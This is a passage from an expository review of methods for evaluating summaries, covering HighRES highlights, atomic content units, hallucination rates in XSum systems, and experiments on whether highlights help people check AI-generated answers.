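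They checked the program's weights against the passages that their own highlighters, three per article, had marked as support for the reference summary. The program's choice of relevant facts correlated with the highlighters' at 0.73, but the weights it gave those facts correlated at only 0.31, so it was better at finding relevant facts than at weighting them by importance.

With the human markings as the standard, BERTSumAbs scored 0.251, and the two older systems, TConvS2S and PTGen, scored 0.227 and 0.218. The fully automatic version gave the same order with wider gaps. This ranking matches the one from HROUGE's unigram precision, where TConvS2S is ahead of PTGen by 0.02, but not the one from its bigram precision, where PTGen is ahead by 0.09, although Xu and colleagues write that it matches both. The unigram lead means little because TConvS2S's own score differs by 0.30 between the two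 runs.

The rerun is also a useful test of HROUGE. BERTSumAbs beats PTGen by almost 9 points on ordinary unigram ROUGE over the full XSum test set, but PTGen still ranks first on HROUGE recall.

### Keeping the reference and changing the question

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues used a simpler way to get agreement among annotators, based on the idea behind the Pyramid method. They split each reference summary into atomic content units, each a single fact with just enough context to make sense. The researchers wrote these units themselves, and crowd workers then decided whether each one was present in a system's summary. The score is the share of units found, and a second version penalizes summaries that are longer than the reference. The researchers collected about 22,000 summary-level judgments on 28 systems across three datasets, including XSum.

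Krippendorff's alpha for these scores was 0.76. Workers from the same pool also gave summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles overall grades from 1 to 5. Alpha for these grades was 0.27 when workers compared a summary with the reference and 0.22 when they compared it with the article. Agreement thus depended little on whether workers used the article or the reference, but replacing overall grades with yes-or-no questions raised it greatly. Shapira and colleagues had argued this, and HighRES kept the overall grades.

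The same experiment raises a problem for any method in which judges grade a summary against its source. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also had workers rate the summaries without seeing the article. Across 12 systems, their ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of workers who did see it. Both groups strongly favoured longer summaries. The workers were apparently rating how much they liked a summary, and seeing the article made little difference to their ratings.

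Length is unlikely to explain the HighRES scores, because XSum summaries are all about the same length and PTGen's summaries scored lower than TConvS2S's despite being longer. But a preference for fluent writing could explain some of PTGen's deficit. Highlights might reduce such effects by drawing raters' attention to the article, but Hardy and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate content from the summary alone, so we can't tell from their experiment.

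Atomic content units avoid this problem, but they again let one writer decide what is important, because each unit comes from a single reference and all units count equally. If a reference covered the Queen's thank-you message and a summary covered her three months of celebrations, judges would probably agree almost perfectly that the summary contained none of the reference's facts, and it would score zero. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement does not make a judgment correct.

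## Can highlights help people judge whether a summary is faithful?

In HighRES, judges rate whether a summary includes the source's important points, not whether the source supports the summary's claims, so an unfaithful summary can still score well.

One of the examples Hardy and colleagues use to illustrate freedom from reference bias has this problem. It is a BBC story about a weather warning in Scotland, printed with summaries from PTGen and TConvS2S. PTGen's summary begins "forecasters have warned of severe thunderstorms across parts of scotland and scotland", but the article text printed with it forecasts ice, snow and wintry showers, and no thunder. Hardy and colleagues nevertheless write that both summaries capture the essence of the article and that a reference-based evaluation would score them unreasonably. In this case the reference would have helped, because the journalist's sentence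 mentions "a risk of ice and snow", which would have given a judge good reason to mark PTGen's summary down.

The two systems' summaries of the Sunderland story also contradict each other about whether Dick Advocaat was appointed or resigned, but Hardy and colleagues use them only to illustrate fluency and clarity.

Researchers call unsupported content a hallucination. The thunderstorms are an extrinsic hallucination because they are not in the source. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source.

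### How often the summaries were unfaithful

A year after HighRES, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how common such errors were. The study used 500 XSum articles, each with the journalist's summary and summaries from four systems, including PTGen and TConvS2S. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article, marked every passage the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. For example, one system's summary of an article about the London mayoral election calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor. This error is intrinsic because the article mentions Khan but doesn't say he is a former mayor. The annotators did not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the article, as hallucinations.

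The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one hallucinated word. A word counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked it, so a looser rule would have given higher percentages.

| Summary | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Either | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 63.3 | 19.9 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 71.5 | 17.7 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 68.1 | 19.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
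| BertS2S | 64.1 | 16.9 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| Journalist | 73.1 | 7.4 | 76.9 | – |

TranS2S and BertS2S were newer systems with the same design, but BertS2S started from a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

HighRES judges had rated the journalists' summaries best, yet about three-quarters of those summaries contained something the article did not support. TConvS2S also lost its lead over PTGen, which can copy from the article. TConvS2S had significantly more extrinsic hallucinations, and the two did not differ significantly on intrinsic ones. These rates describe systems of that period, not current language models, but they cover the two systems that HighRES compared.

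XSum's references are the opening sentences of news stories, where journalists put facts such as names, dates and titles that the rest of the story need not repeat. The opening sentence of the mayoral article correctly dates the election to 2016, but nothing in the rest of the article supports that date.

A system trained on such pairs also learns to add details, but without the journalist's knowledge. Annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful system summaries were true. All three annotators judged the summary true for only 2.6% of PTGen's 500 summaries and 5.4% of TConvS2S's, so more than nine in ten of the unfaithful summaries were not judged true by all three. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them.

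They argue that unsupported details are acceptable if they are true and make the summary better. That is a reasonable view of what readers want, but it makes the judge's job harder, because someone who has only the article can't tell the journalist's "2016" from a date a system invented.

Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged faithfulness fairly consistently, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 for labelling each word as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. HighRES's highlighters reached only 0.19 when marking what was important. Training probably explains part of the gap, since the faithfulness annotators went through two pilot rounds. But people also seem to agree more easily on what an article supports than on what is important in it.

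### Automatic scores and the copied first sentence

ROUGE is a poor guide to faithfulness. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative mayoral nomination. PTGen's summary begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", but it scored 45.7 on unigram ROUGE, far above PTGen's average of 30.0. Across the annotated summaries, unigram ROUGE had a rank correlation of only 0.197 with human judgments of faithfulness.

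An entailment score did better, at 0.431. It is a classifier's estimate of how likely the article is to imply the summary. Maynez and colleagues also used it to pick the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone, but lowered unigram ROUGE from 38.4 to 35.9.

Maynez and colleagues warn that the entailment score is easy to game because it needs no reference. A system could copy the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. They therefore recommend combining entailment with a reference-based score such as ROUGE. HighRES ratings could replace the reference-based score, because a copied first sentence should get a low recall rating if most of the highlights are elsewhere. A separate check for faithfulness would still be needed to catch errors such as the thunderstorms.

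### Salience highlights and evidence highlights

The HighRES heat map uses salience highlights, which mark what is important in the article regardless of what a summary says. To check whether a claim in a summary is faithful, people need evidence highlights, which mark the passages that bear on that claim.

Highlights show judges the evidence for a claim only when the claim concerns something the highlighters thought important. If a summary gets a minor detail wrong, the highlights draw the judge's attention away from the source sentence that would reveal the mistake.

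*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) blurs this difference by citing HighRES as a precedent for highlighting the parts of a source that match the summary, which HighRES does not do. The other precedent it cites, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), fits better. In that study, a program marked the relevant spans in an article and in a claim about it. Crowd workers who checked the claims found the marks helpful, but the researchers cautioned that the marks might have biased the workers.

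### A test with planted errors

Krishna and colleagues tested evidence highlights on summaries of science fiction stories about 5,000 words long. They took 50 short claims, mostly single clauses, from human-written summaries and made them false by changing a name or negating a statement. They adjusted the rest of each summary so that it didn't contradict the altered claim. Annotators judged these claims and 50 unaltered ones. They worked with no highlights, with highlights chosen by a program, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

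| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Median seconds per claim | Median seconds, first five claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Highlights made no real difference to accuracy, and agreement was slightly lower with them. They saved a lot of time on the first few claims, but the advantage disappeared as annotators got to know the story. The program's mistakes can't fully explain why accuracy didn't improve, because hand-picked highlights did no better. A more likely explanation is that people who catch 93% of cases without highlights have little room to improve.

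The planted errors were also of a kind that highlights should expose. If the summary has the wrong character stealing the ship, one sentence of the story is enough to refute it. An extrinsic hallucination, such as the thunderstorms in the summary of the Scottish weather story, is harder to refute because no sentence in the story is about them. A program can highlight the nearest match, perhaps the sentence about showers, but the judge still has to look through the rest of the story before concluding that the claim has no support. Most of the hallucinations Maynez and colleagues found were extrinsic.

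Of five annotators who had used the highlights on real machine summaries, four found them useful only sometimes. The highlights worked best when a summary nearly copied the source. One annotator wrote that for inaccurate summaries the highlights "were often a mess". Three said that highlights could not replace reading the whole document, and the other two thought they sometimes could for the stories. When the highlighted passages did not support a claim, annotators searched the document for names and synonyms.

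These results may not carry over to HighRES. Krishna and colleagues point out that XSum articles are much shorter, so judges need less help finding the evidence. Reading a whole article takes about two minutes.

Changing how annotators rated faithfulness affected their agreement more than adding highlights did. Some annotators gave each story summary a single faithfulness rating out of 100. Others marked each clause as faithful or not, and the score was the percentage of faithful clauses. The average standard deviation between people scoring the same summary was 18.5 points for the overall ratings and 6.8 for the clause-based scores. For biomedical articles, the figures were 11.8 and 7.3. Averaging many yes-or-no answers evens out individual mistakes, which explains some of the difference, but the two methods ranked the systems in the same order.

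A one-sentence XSum summary has only two or three such units, so the gain would probably be smaller there. But a judge who had to assess PTGen's mention of severe thunderstorms separately could hardly overlook it.

### What happens when people check AI answers

Evidence highlights helped a great deal in at least one experiment on short documents. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave people medical notes of about 300 words with summaries by GPT-4. In one version, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty participants answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real hallucinations. With the highlighting, 28 of 40 answers were correct (70%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without it. Participants also took less time per question, 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9.

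The links can also help readers spot some extrinsic hallucinations, since a phrase with no basis in the note may have no link. A missing link is only a clue, because the linking program can also miss a genuine match. The task was also easier in one important way than rating a summary. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote questions that depended on a conflict between the summary and the note, so the questions directed readers to the faulty claim, which someone rating a summary has to find alone.

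Highlights can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. They then had 63 students each check ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. Highlights cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds. Students with highlights recognized right answers slightly more often (84% versus 79%) but caught wrong ones much less often (55% versus 72%).

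The harm is better established than the benefit. If the two groups were about the same size and the published spreads measure variation between students, the drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain on right answers is about 0.9.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still improve accuracy overall, because models are right more often than not. By their figures, though, highlights help overall only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. About 75% of the XSum summaries of 2020 were unfaithful. Admittedly, checking an answer to an arithmetic problem is different from checking a summary. A model can quote every number in the question correctly and then add them wrongly, and highlights on the numbers make such an answer look well grounded.

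A smaller experiment, reported in *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), found no such harm. It studied people checking the work of a web agent, an AI system that browses websites to complete a task such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The paper's tool reopens the pages the agent relied on and highlights the evidence. Fourteen participants each did four tasks with the tool and four with an ordinary display of the answer and source links. Correctly completed tasks took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. Accuracy was 82.1% with the tool and 75.0% without it, not a significant difference (p = .29).

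That gap amounts to four trials out of 56 in each condition. On wrong answers alone, participants succeeded 68% of the time with the tool and 61% without it, but the sample is too small to tell whether the highlights helped or hurt. Confidence rose more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale, and some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps. Participants could also use the live website to find the right answer themselves, which people judging summaries can't do.

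The largest of these experiments, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), compared different kinds of help. It had 162 people check answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from popular science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group got the full article, another got only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third got only an AI-written explanation of the answer. The last column of the table is estimated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

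| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people made very different mistakes. Those with explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, while those with paragraphs were, if anything, too suspicious. Irons and colleagues think people stay alert when a tool only finds information for them and become complacent when it also recommends a verdict. However, their explanations were unusually one-sided because the model was prompted to justify whatever answer it received.

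This may also explain the result with the students. The highlights they saw came from the same model that had written the answer, so they worked partly as an endorsement. Highlights from a word-matching program don't work that way, and neither do those in HighRES, because its highlighters never see the summary. The HighRES heat map should therefore be less likely to make a false summary look true.

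The three paragraphs seemed to work less well for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as its main finding. People with the full article were the most accurate on these, although the difference between them and the paragraph group was just short of statistically significant. A one-sentence news summary also draws on several parts of an article, but HighRES judges can see the whole article, with the highlights marked on it.
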